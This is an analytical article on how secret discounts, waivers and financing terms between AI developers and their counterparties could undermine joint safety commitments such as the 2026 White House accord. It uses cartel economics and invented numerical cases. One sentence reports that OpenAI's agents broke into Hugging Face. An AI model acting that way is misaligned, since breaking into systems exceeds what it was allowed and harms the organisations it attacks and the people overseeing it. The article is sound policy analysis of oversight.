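# Hidden concessions that undermine joint safety commitments by AI developers

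## Joint safety commitments and what counts as a hidden concession

A joint commitment is a safety promise that several AI developers announce together or adopt in matching form. The largest developers have made several since 2023, on matters ranging from testing models before release to hiring outside auditors. None of them included a penalty for breaking it. A signatory (a company that has made the promise) is held to its word mostly by its reputation, its own view of the danger, and its belief that rivals are keeping theirs.

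A hidden concession is an undisclosed benefit or exemption that a signatory gives or receives and that either breaches a joint commitment or weakens the reason to keep it. For example, a cloud provider might secretly halve its prices for a developer that has promised to slow down, or a developer might secretly switch off a safety restriction for one valued customer. Each contract is between two companies, so the other signatories and the public, who rely on the joint commitment, normally never see it.

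### What the developers have promised

The pattern goes back to the voluntary safety commitments that the Biden administration brokered in July and September 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Seven companies joined in July and eight more in September. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models' security before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

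Sixteen companies adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a framework stating the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that level. Because each company sets its own limit, anyone looking for a breach has to start from that company's framework rather than the joint text.

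In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

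The September posts endorsed a direction and little more. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the post in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay and added that the details still needed working through. Anthropic committed on its own to the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated effort. A true pacing agreement, in which developers accept a limit on how fast they advance, needs a number or a date that an outsider can hold a company to, and the September posts included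 neither.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, on 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI). The National Law Review lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI; the White House's later statement has SpaceX in xAI's place. The text fills one page. Under it, each company should put in place four layers of control:

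1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes what is wrong;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
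4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. The National Law Review considers these omissions the framework's main weakness. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump called it "morally binding". Zvi Mowshowitz, who published the text in his newsletter thezvi, still expects the companies to comply, because the provisions are so basic that no company could comfortably admit to ignoring them. But he also points out that OpenAI already had a board committee of this sort before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that the committee either wasn't involved or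 failed to act.

The accord contains nothing about prices, the supply of computing power, investment or special access for particular customers, and it sets no limit on the pace of development. A signatory could therefore take a very large secret subsidy without contradicting any of its text.

The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December 2026. That day, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced a first set of dates, which Reuters reported. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds an item on cybersecurity and biosecurity that is not in the Reuters report.

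| Due | What the signatories agreed to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Reuters |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models from reaching digital or technical systems in unexpected ways | Reuters |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | The News International |
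| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Reuters |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Reuters |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports the news site Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, within limits, because a deadline makes it possible to say that a company is late. But the board meeting is only an aim, the standards are internal, and the consequences of missing a deadline are still unclear. A company could also meet all five items without anyone outside it reading any of its commercial contracts.

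Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat reports that its main job would be to set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises. Meta, xAI and Nvidia opposed the body, Mowshowitz writes, though all three signed the accord. If the body opens, only three of the accord's six signatories will have accepted its benchmarks.

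On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both measures, along with OpenAI's statement that its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. These are decisions by single companies, not joint commitments, but they matter here because a developer has now said publicly that holding back puts it at a disadvantage. A concession that changes who bears that disadvantage, or how large it is, can change whether a company keeps holding back.

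### Who trades what with whom

Developers depend on others for nearly everything that a safety commitment might constrain. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. They also need money to buy it, paying customers, and governments that will let them build and sell. Each of these relationships gives a counterparty, meaning the other party to a signatory's contract, a way to do the signatory a favour.

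| Counterparty | What it can give a developer | What it can get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Compute, credits, priority when capacity is short, investment | Fees, long purchase commitments, the right to resell models |
| Chip maker | Chips, early delivery, loans or guarantees, investment | Large orders, influence over technical choices |
| Investor | Cash, at once or in stages | Shares, information, sometimes a board seat |
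| Customer | Fees, guaranteed volume, a well-known name | Discounts, earlier access, fewer restrictions |
| Government | Contracts, permits, lenient enforcement | Access to models, testing before release |
| Auditor or evaluator | A favourable finding | Fees, access to models, later work |

The roles overlap, which makes concessions harder to see. Google trains its own models, sells cloud computing and designs chips. Nvidia signed the accord and sells chips to other signatories. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud businesses and hold stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. Mowshowitz noticed that both attended the White House meeting but did not visibly sign, and he could not tell whether they had declined or had not been asked. They are among the companies best placed to grant a concession on compute, and neither is known to have promised anything under the accord.

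The government also has several roles. Trump signed the accord, and his administration is following up on it through a Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring, the force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and the chief technology officer of the Department of War, which buys AI systems. A developer that wants a contract from one official and leniency from the other may find itself reporting on its safety controls to both. The government therefore belongs on any list of possible counterparties, although this overlap is not evidence of a bargain.

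The same two companies may deal with each other as buyer and seller, lender and borrower, or investor and investment, so a favour may not appear in the contract where one would look for it. For example, a cloud provider can charge a developer full price for chips and return part of the money by overpaying for the developer's shares. The relevant figure is the effective price, which is what the buyer pays after accounting for credits, cheap loans, share purchases and other benefits.

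### Three tests

An arrangement is a hidden concession only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does it have value to the party that receives it, compared with the terms that party would otherwise have got?
2. Are the people who rely on the commitment unaware of it?
3. Does it breach the commitment, or weaken somebody's reason to keep it?

Value is the easiest to establish, provided the concession is compared with what the recipient would otherwise have received. A 20 per cent discount that every large buyer gets has value against the list price, but it is no favour to any one of them. Exemptions count as well as money. Permission to use a model a month before competitors may be worth more than a discount, even if it does not appear on an invoice.

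The test of knowledge depends on who relies on the commitment, and that varies. In a pacing agreement it is chiefly the other signatories, who each give something up because the rest do. The accord's closing lines describe the confidence its four layers should give "each company, its customers, and the public", which is a much wider group. Telling one member of the group does not inform the others. If a developer tells an official about a special arrangement and the official keeps it to himself, the arrangement is still hidden from the developer's rivals. Those who rely on the commitment also have to know the relevant terms. Rivals may have read in the press that a developer gets cheap compute without knowing that the low price lapses unless the developer trains a new model by June.

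The test of effect causes the most trouble. To identify a breach, one compares the signatory's conduct with its promise, and a vague promise is hard to breach. The accord's first layer calls for "robust" internal controls, and a company could loosen its controls a good deal before they plainly stopped being robust. To judge whether an arrangement weakens the reason to keep a promise, one has to compare what the signatory gains by keeping its word with what it gains by breaking it, and ask whether the arrangement changes the difference. The size of a benefit therefore matters less than its conditions. A gift of $100 million that arrives whatever the signatory does leaves the difference about the same, though a richer company may be better able to withstand the consequences of a breach. A gift of $10 million that arrives only after a breach changes the difference by $10 million.

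The third question uses the word "somebody's" because a concession can remove the other companies' reason to keep their promises even when the company that receives it is still content to keep its own.

### Four routes

A concession can break a joint commitment directly. The clearest example is a safeguard waiver, which permits a named customer to use a model with some safety restrictions removed, when the developers had jointly promised that no customer would have such permission. Comparing the text of the waiver with the text of the commitment is enough to prove the breach, without any analysis of incentives.

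A concession can also offset what a developer loses by keeping its promise. This is often harmless. A public fund that paid for every signatory's safety audits, for example, would make the accord easier to keep. But a secret offset undermines an agreement that depends on equal sacrifice. Suppose several developers agree to slow down, and one of them secretly receives enough cheap compute to make up through other research what it loses by delaying a large training run. It has kept the letter of the agreement and given up nothing, while its rivals have lost ground. Once they find out, they have little reason to continue. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's essay of 30 November called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose out to faster competitors. A secret offset puts every other signatory at that same disadvantage.

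A benefit may instead reward breaking the promise. Milestone financing, which an investor releases only when the recipient reaches a set target, can do this even if nobody intends it. If the developer can reach a revenue target only by releasing a model before the agreed tests are finished, the investor is in effect paying the developer not to finish them. This can happen even if neither side mentioned safety. They may have signed the financing long before the joint commitment existed. If so, the developer should have told the other signatories about it when it joined.

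The remaining route is through the evaluator: if an evaluator has something to lose by reporting a problem, a commitment can fail while every report on it is favourable. The National Law Review distinguishes an auditor appointed by a government agency from one hired and paid by the company under audit. That payment is not a hidden concession, because everybody knows about it. Hidden concessions would include a secret bonus for finishing before a product launch, a promise of consulting work the following year, or valuable access to a model that the auditor could not otherwise afford. This route deserves early attention because the six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the accord sets no independence standard for them. It is also the only one of the four routes that puts all the other checks in doubt, since the board committee relies on the auditor's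 reports.

How much the other routes matter depends on the commitment. The accord does not limit pace or price, so a compute subsidy would conflict little with it. The same subsidy could make a pacing agreement fail, if the developers ever reached one. The Seoul commitments fall between these two cases, because a company that would receive a large payment for releasing a model has a motive to judge the risk tolerable under a framework it wrote itself.

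None of the events described so far is a confirmed case of a secret commercial concession breaking a joint AI safety commitment, and the examples are not allegations against any company. The reason to look for such concessions is that developers may have incentives to make them. Developers and their own employees have said that competitive pressure is real, there are no penalties, and most of the contracts are private. An empty public record would not settle whether such concessions exist, because successful ones would be kept secret.

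### The tests applied to four invented cases

Suppose a bank's use of one developer's model would cost $50 million a year at list price, and the developer charges $40 million under a confidential contract. This is an ordinary volume discount. Any customer that bought as much could have the same terms, and the bank gets the same model as everyone else, with the same restrictions and at the same time. Other companies don't know the price, but nothing in the contract breaches a safety promise or makes one less worth keeping. It would be more than a volume discount if, to keep the contract, the developer had to supply a new model before the end of a testing period it had promised to observe.

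In the next case, four developers jointly announce that they will not let any customer use their models without a filter that blocks dangerous biological information. One of them wants a large pharmaceutical company as a client, but the filter gets in the way of the company's scientists. The developer removes it for them through a side letter, a separate agreement that changes the terms of a main contract for one party. Both benefit, because the client gets a tool that its competitors lack and the developer gets the client. The waiver directly contradicts the announcement, and the public and the other three developers don't know about it. It is a hidden concession even if the scientists are trustworthy and their work is admirable. If the announcement had included an exception for vetted researchers, and the developer had vetted these scientists, the same waiver would not have breached the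 commitment. The developer's main mistake may have been to sign a stricter promise than it could keep, but the remedy for that is to amend the promise in public.

Suppose three developers agree not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. A cloud provider secretly sells one of them 100 million chip-hours at $1.50 each, when the going rate is $3, and the hours expire after five months. The developer's permitted work will use 40 million hours, and it can use the other 60 million only by starting a run of the forbidden size. The discount is worth $60 million if the developer keeps the agreement and $150 million if it breaks it. The other two developers do not know that $90 million now depends on a breach, so the sale meets all three tests.

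The subsidy undermines the commitment mainly because the hours expire. If they were good for a full year, the developer could wait out the six months, use the remaining hours afterwards, and benefit from the $90 million subsidy without breaking its commitment. The subsidy might still cushion the developer against a cost that its rivals bear in full. This is the offsetting route again, and it calls for a closer look at what the developer does with the savings. Whether $90 million outweighs what a developer would lose by getting caught is a separate calculation.

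Finally, suppose the same cloud provider posts the same offer, including its expiry date, on its public price list, open to any developer. The offer is as valuable as before and, if anything, threatens the slowdown more, since all three developers now have a reason to break it. But it is not a hidden concession, because everyone can see it and the other signatories can object or change the agreement to account for it. It may still be a serious problem. If the published price has unpublished conditions, the tests apply to those conditions.

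### Why confidentiality alone proves nothing

Businesses keep contracts private for reasons unrelated to safety. If a supplier reveals one customer's discount, all its other customers will ask for the same. Contracts may also contain personal data or describe security arrangements that would help a thief. Rivals who show each other their prices risk breaking competition law. Even the accord lets signatories keep their audit reports private.

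If most harmless contracts are confidential, confidentiality is only weak evidence that a contract contains a hidden concession. Suppose that 1 contract in 100 contains a hidden concession, and that all of these contracts are confidential, as are 95 per cent of the harmless ones. An investigator who learns only that a contract is confidential should raise the estimated probability that it contains a hidden concession from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. Learning that a discount in the contract expires a month before an agreed slowdown ends should raise the estimate much more, because few harmless contracts would have that feature by accident.

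A ban on confidential terms would affect almost every contract in the industry, and rule-makers would learn very little from it. Nearly every company declines to publish its contracts. Fellow signatories have more reason to worry when a developer won't let anyone check its contracts against its safety promises, even in confidence.

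## Working out whether a concession threatens a commitment

Whether a secret $90 million concession would lead a developer to break its commitment depends on how soon the other developers would find out and what it would lose once they did. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mainly in cartels, which are groups of competitors that agree to keep prices up or output down. As in a cartel, each member of a joint safety commitment might do best by secretly breaking it while the others kept it. But joint safety commitments also differ from cartels in ways that can change whether a concession would lead a developer to break one.

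### Why a secret discount is worse than an open one

A cartel member gains little by cutting its price openly, because its rivals will match the cut. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) observed that a member who can cut prices secretly earns more than one who conforms, and concluded that enforcing a price agreement mostly means detecting secret cuts. If members are slow to notice cuts, or miss some, the cartel has to keep its price only slightly above the competitive level so that nobody gains much by cheating. By the same reasoning, developers who cannot check on one another can rely only on commitments that require little sacrifice, and the White House accord may be one of these.

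Stigler also worked out that sellers save secret discounts for a few large buyers, because each extra discount raises the risk of discovery. If the chance that some rival hears of any one discount is r, the chance that a rival hears of at least one out of n is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r at 1 per cent, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being found out, and one who gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Compute contracts are few and very large. At the same 1 per cent, a cloud provider that gave secret terms to three developers would run only about a 3 per cent risk of discovery.

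The seller can also disguise the discount as something other than a price. Stigler lists reciprocal purchasing and patent licences among the forms that rivals find hardest to detect, and both would fit easily into a deal between a cloud provider and a developer. The buyer also has a reason to keep quiet, since a seller may withdraw a discount once it becomes known. Stigler quotes a US Labor Department survey of steel prices in 1939, in which one very large buyer refused to give its purchase prices for fear of breaking confidence with the mills. It gave only percentage changes, but one of these was a rise of nearly 50 per cent, which suggested that it had been getting much bigger discounts than smaller customers.

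Rivals usually have only indirect evidence, such as the loss of a customer, and customers leave for many reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to that of a gambler who suspects a loaded die. The gambler expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20. Bad luck alone would produce at least 20 losses in 50 rounds about 1 time in 12, at least 40 in 100 about 1 time in 50, and at least 400 in 1,000 almost never. Developers have far fewer observations to work with. If a company releases three major models a year, a rival who suspects it of skipping tests could wait a decade for a clear statistical pattern.

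Pooling information makes cheating easier to detect. In one of Stigler's examples, ten sellers serve 100 buyers, and 90 per cent of buyers normally stay with their supplier. A cheat can then raise its sales by about 50 per cent before any single rival has grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals combine their figures, the limit drops to about 29 per cent. But as Stigler notes, one of the companies contributing figures may be the cheat.

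### How an agreement can fail when nobody cheats

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member overproduces and when demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume cooperating.

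Each member weighs the extra profit from overproducing against the added risk of setting off a price war. If the cartel has chosen the trigger and the length of the price war well, the risk outweighs the extra profit, so in the model "no firm ever defects". Price wars still break out because demand is sometimes weak. Every member knows that weak demand was the cause, but they must go through with the price war because overproducing would become worthwhile if they let low prices pass. No member gains by staying out of the price war, since competing is the best response when everyone else competes.

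A safety agreement can collapse without anyone breaching it, so a collapse does not prove that there was a breach, let alone that a hidden concession was responsible. Suppose a developer's new model is far better than its rivals expected. They may conclude that the developer exceeded an agreed limit on training, and resume racing, when it had actually found a more efficient method. A false rumour of a secret compute deal could have the same effect. An honest signatory therefore benefits from being able to prove that it has no such deal.

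Green and Porter's model assumes a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce and cannot punish one firm without punishing all. AI development is not stable, and developers choose much more than quantity. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that Stigler assumed firms' prices are secret and their sales public, whereas Green and Porter assumed that each firm's output is secret and the price public. An AI developer normally keeps both the price and the quantity of its compute private, so its rivals may have less information than the firms in either model.

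### The basic test

Suppose a signatory earns c in each period when it complies, d in each period when it secretly breaches, and p in each period after the agreement has collapsed. Assume d > c > p, so undetected cheating earns the most and an open race earns the least. The discount factor δ is what one dollar of next period's earnings is worth today. It is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now and the agreement might end for some unrelated reason.

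A signatory that always complies earns c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ).

Suppose first that a breach always stays hidden for exactly T periods, after which the others abandon the agreement for good. T is the detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other signatories. The cheat earns d for T periods and p from then on, which is worth

d(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) + δ^T × p/(1 − δ).

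Compliance pays if c/(1 − δ) is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

**δ^T ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).**

The numerator is what the signatory gains each period while it cheats undetected. The denominator is how far its earnings fall when the cheating ends in collapse. A longer lag makes δ^T smaller, so the condition fails if the lag is long enough.

Discovery may instead be a matter of luck. If the others have a chance q of catching the breach in each period, the value V of cheating satisfies

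V = d + δ[(1 − q)V + q × p/(1 − δ)].

That is, the cheat earns d now, and next period it either carries on cheating or faces the collapse. Solving for V and comparing it with c/(1 − δ) shows that compliance pays when

**q ≥ (d − c)(1 − δ)/(δ(c − p)).**

The numbers in this example are invented. One unit is $10 million and one period is a quarter, with c = 10, d = 14, p = 6 and δ = 0.9. Then (d − c)/(d − p) is 4/8, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, compliance pays if a breach would stay hidden for at most six quarters. Compliance is worth $1 billion, while a breach is worth $975 million if it stays hidden for six quarters and $1.017 billion if it stays hidden for seven. If discovery is random, with probability q each quarter, compliance pays when q is at least 0.4/3.6, or about 11 per cent.

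Suppose a cloud provider secretly offers a subsidy that raises d from 14 to 20. The fraction rises to 10/14, or 0.71. The longest lag at which compliance is still the better choice falls to 3 quarters, and the required chance of detection rises to 28 per cent a quarter. Over a full year, the required chance rises from about 38 per cent to about 73 per cent. An annual audit that never missed a breach would be frequent enough without the subsidy but not with it. Signatories who didn't know about the subsidy would go on relying on that audit.

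### How the terms of a concession change the result

A concession can change any of the four numbers, depending on when its recipient benefits from it. The table starts from the same invented example and changes one thing at a time.

| Secret change | c | d | p | δ | Longest lag at which compliance pays | Chance of detection needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 quarters | 11% |
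| Subsidy of 6 while breaching | 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.9 | 3 quarters | 28% |
| Guarantee of 2 after a collapse | 10 | 14 | 8 | 0.9 | 3 quarters | 22% |
| Gift of 6 whatever happens | 16 | 20 | 12 | 0.9 | 6 quarters | 11% |
| Payment of 2 while complying | 12 | 14 | 6 | 0.9 | 13 quarters | 4% |
| Pressing need for cash | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.8 | 3 quarters | 25% |

A promise of priority access to chips if the slowdown ends protects the developer from the loss that was supposed to deter it from cheating. Such a guarantee, worth 2 a quarter, therefore cuts the permissible lag as much as a subsidy worth 6. An investigator who looks only for rewards for cheating would miss it, because it looks like prudent planning and gives the developer nothing while the agreement lasts.

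The payment for complying makes the recipient more reliable, but it is also a secret offset, which can lead the other members to leave the agreement. The test has to be run separately for each signatory, using that signatory's own estimate of c.

The invented cloud deal in which $90 million depended on a breach needs a small change to the formula, because the money comes only once. A one-off gain of B turns the condition into

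δ^T ≥ (d − c + (1 − δ)B)/(d − p).

With the original numbers and B = 9, the right-hand side is 0.61, and the longest permissible lag falls from 6 quarters to 4. This assumes that the developers expect to keep renewing their slowdown. If it will end for good after six months, a developer that cheats in the first quarter and gets caught at the end of it loses only one quarter of cooperation, worth $36 million today. It gains $130 million, made up of the usual $40 million from cheating and the $90 million subsidy. Even without the subsidy, it would gain slightly more than it lost. A short agreement with a fixed end therefore can't rely on the threat of collapse to deter a breach. It needs a deterrent that outlasts it, such as a penalty or the loss of a place in later agreements.

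False alarms make the test harder to pass, for the reason that Green and Porter identified. If a compliant signatory faces a chance f each quarter that the others will wrongly conclude it has cheated and abandon the agreement, compliance is worth less, and the requirement becomes

q ≥ [(d − c)(1 − δ) + δf(d − p)]/(δ(c − p)).

In the original example, each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate, q, by two points. If false alarms occur at 5 per cent a quarter, q must be at least 21 per cent, and the secret subsidy raises that minimum to 45 per cent. Signatories who respond to every rumour may therefore weaken the agreement, because they increase the rate of false alarms.

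Outsiders cannot know c, d and p precisely, and the company itself can only guess at p. An investigator can still try a range of values and see whether the concession changes the answer for most of them. Establishing which of these numbers a contract term changes, and in which direction, is often easier than estimating any of them.

### Evidence from a railway cartel

The most closely studied test of these ideas comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of US railways that controlled freight between Chicago and the East Coast in the 1880s. It began with three members. Railway cartels were legal in the United States until 1887, according to a lecture transcript from MIT OpenCourseWare, so the railways could openly hire a manager, Albert Fink. His work included collecting detailed figures on what each railway shipped out of Chicago.

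Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to find out whether the railways had switched between cooperation and price wars, or whether ordinary changes in demand and costs could explain their prices. Slides by Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, describe the data as 328 weekly observations of total grain shipments, the official price, whether ships could use the Great Lakes, and whether newspapers reported a price war. (Stock and Watson, in *Documentation for JEC Data*, count 326 weeks, although their numbering runs to 328.)

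High demand raises the price, and a high price reduces the quantity shipped, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the lakes were free of ice, ships took some of the grain, which lowered demand for rail without directly changing what the railways charged for a given quantity. Porter used this change to estimate the railways' pricing. To estimate demand, Porter used the switches between cooperation and price wars, which changed what the railways charged without changing how much rail transport shippers wanted at a given price.

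Porter identified the cartel's price wars in two ways. In one, he relied on newspaper reports. In the other, he treated the state of the cartel as unknown and estimated it statistically from prices and quantities. The statistical version fitted the data better. It classified about 28 per cent of the weeks as price wars and estimated substantially higher prices in the cooperative weeks. Porter rejected the hypothesis that the cartel never switched between cooperation and price wars. In an illustration with parameters close to Porter's estimates, Green and Porter get about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks.

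This is good evidence that the cartel moved between two states, but weaker evidence about why. Ellison (1994) looked for the causes in the same cartel. He found that price wars came in unbroken stretches, and that they were more likely after one railway had taken an unusually large share of traffic or after demand had been unexpectedly low. Both patterns fit railways reacting to signs of possible cheating. But the effects were only marginally significant, and he judged them too weak to deter cheating. His explanations for the weak effects include a badly designed cartel and errors in dating the price wars. He also found indications of some secret price cuts. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, later reworked Porter's analysis to account for outside transport rates and commodity-market shocks, which Porter had left out.

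Porter's price series uses official prices, which would not include secret discounts. His study can show that cooperation broke down repeatedly, but not how often a particular railway gave a particular shipper a better deal. The railways also had price wars despite Fink's shipment figures, so collecting data centrally does not guarantee stability.

*The JEC Revisited*, another study of the same cartel, compares the heavily indebted railways with the express companies of the period, which were creditors. The express companies had their own cartel, which had no breakdowns in the same years. A theoretical model in the study also implies that firms burdened with debt are less likely to keep an agreement going. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two cartels differed in more than their finances. But the study is a reason to include a developer's loans in the test as well as its discounts,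 especially if a repayment or the next round of funding depends on releasing a model by a certain date.

### Where the cartel analogy breaks down

A cartel's members profit from restraint because their customers pay higher prices, so c is greater than p. When AI developers slow down to make their models safer, much of the benefit goes to people outside the agreement, while the developers bear most of the cost. A company that counts only its own profit may therefore find c barely higher than p, or lower. If p in the example were 9.6 instead of 6, the formula would require a detection rate of 111 per cent, which means the company would cheat even if the others were certain to catch it within a quarter. No amount of monitoring would prevent this. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a fine for breaches or a rule that slowed the competition too.

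The developers who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 implied that they would prefer a shared slowdown to a race. If they meant it, c is greater than p for them. The size of the gap is unknown, and a developer has an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

Because safety benefits many people, much of the public would want a safety agreement to hold, whereas a cartel's customers want it to fail. Employees or journalists who learn of a breach therefore have a reason to report it, which may raise q. But the recipient of a secret discount still has a strong reason to stay silent, so public support helps less in detecting concessions than in detecting breaches such as the release of a dangerous model, which users can test themselves.

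The basic test includes only the loss from the agreement's collapse, but a company caught breaking a safety promise might also lose customers and staff, or face a lawsuit. If getting caught also costs a one-off amount F, the term (c − p) in the formula for q becomes (c − p) + (1 − δ)F. In the example, an F of 20, or two quarters' normal earnings, lowers the required detection rate from 11 to about 7 per cent, and from 28 to about 19 per cent with the secret subsidy. Modern cartels are generally illegal and cannot ask a court to enforce their terms, but a government could make a safety agreement enforceable. The White House accord has no penalties, so F would have to come from elsewhere.

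A harder problem is whether the other signatories would abandon the agreement. In Green and Porter's model, the cartel loses some profit for a limited time during a price war. If developers resumed racing because one of them had cheated, they would expose themselves and everyone else to the danger that led them to slow down. A developer planning a secret breach might reasonably bet that the others wouldn't resume racing. If they abandoned the agreement after only half of the breaches they caught, and otherwise did nothing, the required detection rate would double, to 22 per cent without the subsidy and 56 per cent with it. Smaller, graded responses may deter breaches better than a threat to abandon the agreement that nobody believes.

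On the other hand, the agreement might collapse without any developer deciding to punish another, because each could refuse to fall behind a rival that is already racing. The threat would then be credible, but the result would be the race the agreement was meant to prevent. It is hard to predict which reaction is more likely, and it may depend on how dangerous the developers think the next models are.

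The test also leaves out companies that never signed. New entrants and the need to renegotiate terms have historically caused cartels more trouble than cheating. A safety agreement could pass the test for every signatory and still fail because an outsider overtook them all.

### When knowing more about rivals increases the risk

So far, better information has made agreements safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a race with no agreement. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended,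 there is a disaster. The teams also have a degree of enmity, e. At e = 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2 and neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to reduce safety to catch up. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind also has a reason to reduce safety.

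Public information isn't always the worst case. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, the formulas give a risk of about 30 per cent when capabilities are public and 33 per cent when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and his co-authors find that this reversal can occur when enmity is low and skill counts for relatively little compared with risk-taking. (Anyone reusing their formulas should recompute the one for private information when µ is below en − e + 1, where n is the number of teams. The printed version doesn't follow from the integral that precedes it, which gives a risk of 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).)

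Several assumptions produce these results. The teams choose their safety level once, so no team can respond later to a rival that chose a lower one. The winner takes everything, and a small lead is enough to win. Capabilities are independent random draws from the same range, although real developers buy chips from the same suppliers and hire from the same pool of researchers. Most importantly for joint commitments, "information" in this model means knowledge of how capable the teams are. The model has no promises in it, so it doesn't cover knowledge of whether teams are keeping them. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

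The model is therefore an argument against publishing everything to check whether a signatory complies, but not against checking itself. Publishing prices has sometimes had a similar drawback, because it helped sellers collude. A compute contract may show that a discount expires before a slowdown ends, which the other signatories need to know. But it also shows how many chips the developer will have next spring, and a rival that learned it was just behind or just ahead might respond by testing less.

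## Reading compute, pricing and financing contracts

Judging whether a concession threatens a safety commitment requires an estimate of what the concession is worth, and few contracts include one. A reader has to collect every agreement between the two companies and their subsidiaries, convert the terms into a single effective price, and then work out how much of the benefit depends on what the developer does about its commitment.

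### Calculating an effective price

In this invented example, a supplier lists some compute at $100 million. A credit cuts the bill to $90 million, so the invoice shows a 10 per cent discount. The supplier accepts a five-year note (a written promise to pay later) at 6 per cent a year instead of cash. The interest is capitalised quarterly, meaning that it is added to the debt each quarter rather than paid in cash. Any other lender would have charged 10 per cent on the same basis.

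Five years is 20 quarters, and 6 per cent a year is 1.5 per cent a quarter, so at the end the developer owes

$90m × 1.015^20 = $121.2m.

To find what that payment costs today, discount it at the market rate of 2.5 per cent a quarter:

$121.2m ÷ 1.025^20 = $74.0m.

The developer has bought $100 million of compute for about $74 million, a 26 per cent discount. The cheap loan is worth $16 million, which is more than the credit, but it does not appear on the invoice. Other benefits also lower the effective price. If the supplier also pays $20 million for shares that any other investor would value at $16 million, the effective price falls to $70 million. The value of anything the developer gives in return, such as early use of its next model, is added to the price.

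The answer depends heavily on the market rate:

| Market rate | Present cost of the $90m note | Discount from list price |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $90.0m | 10% |
| 7% | $85.7m | 14% |
| 8.5% | $79.6m | 20% |
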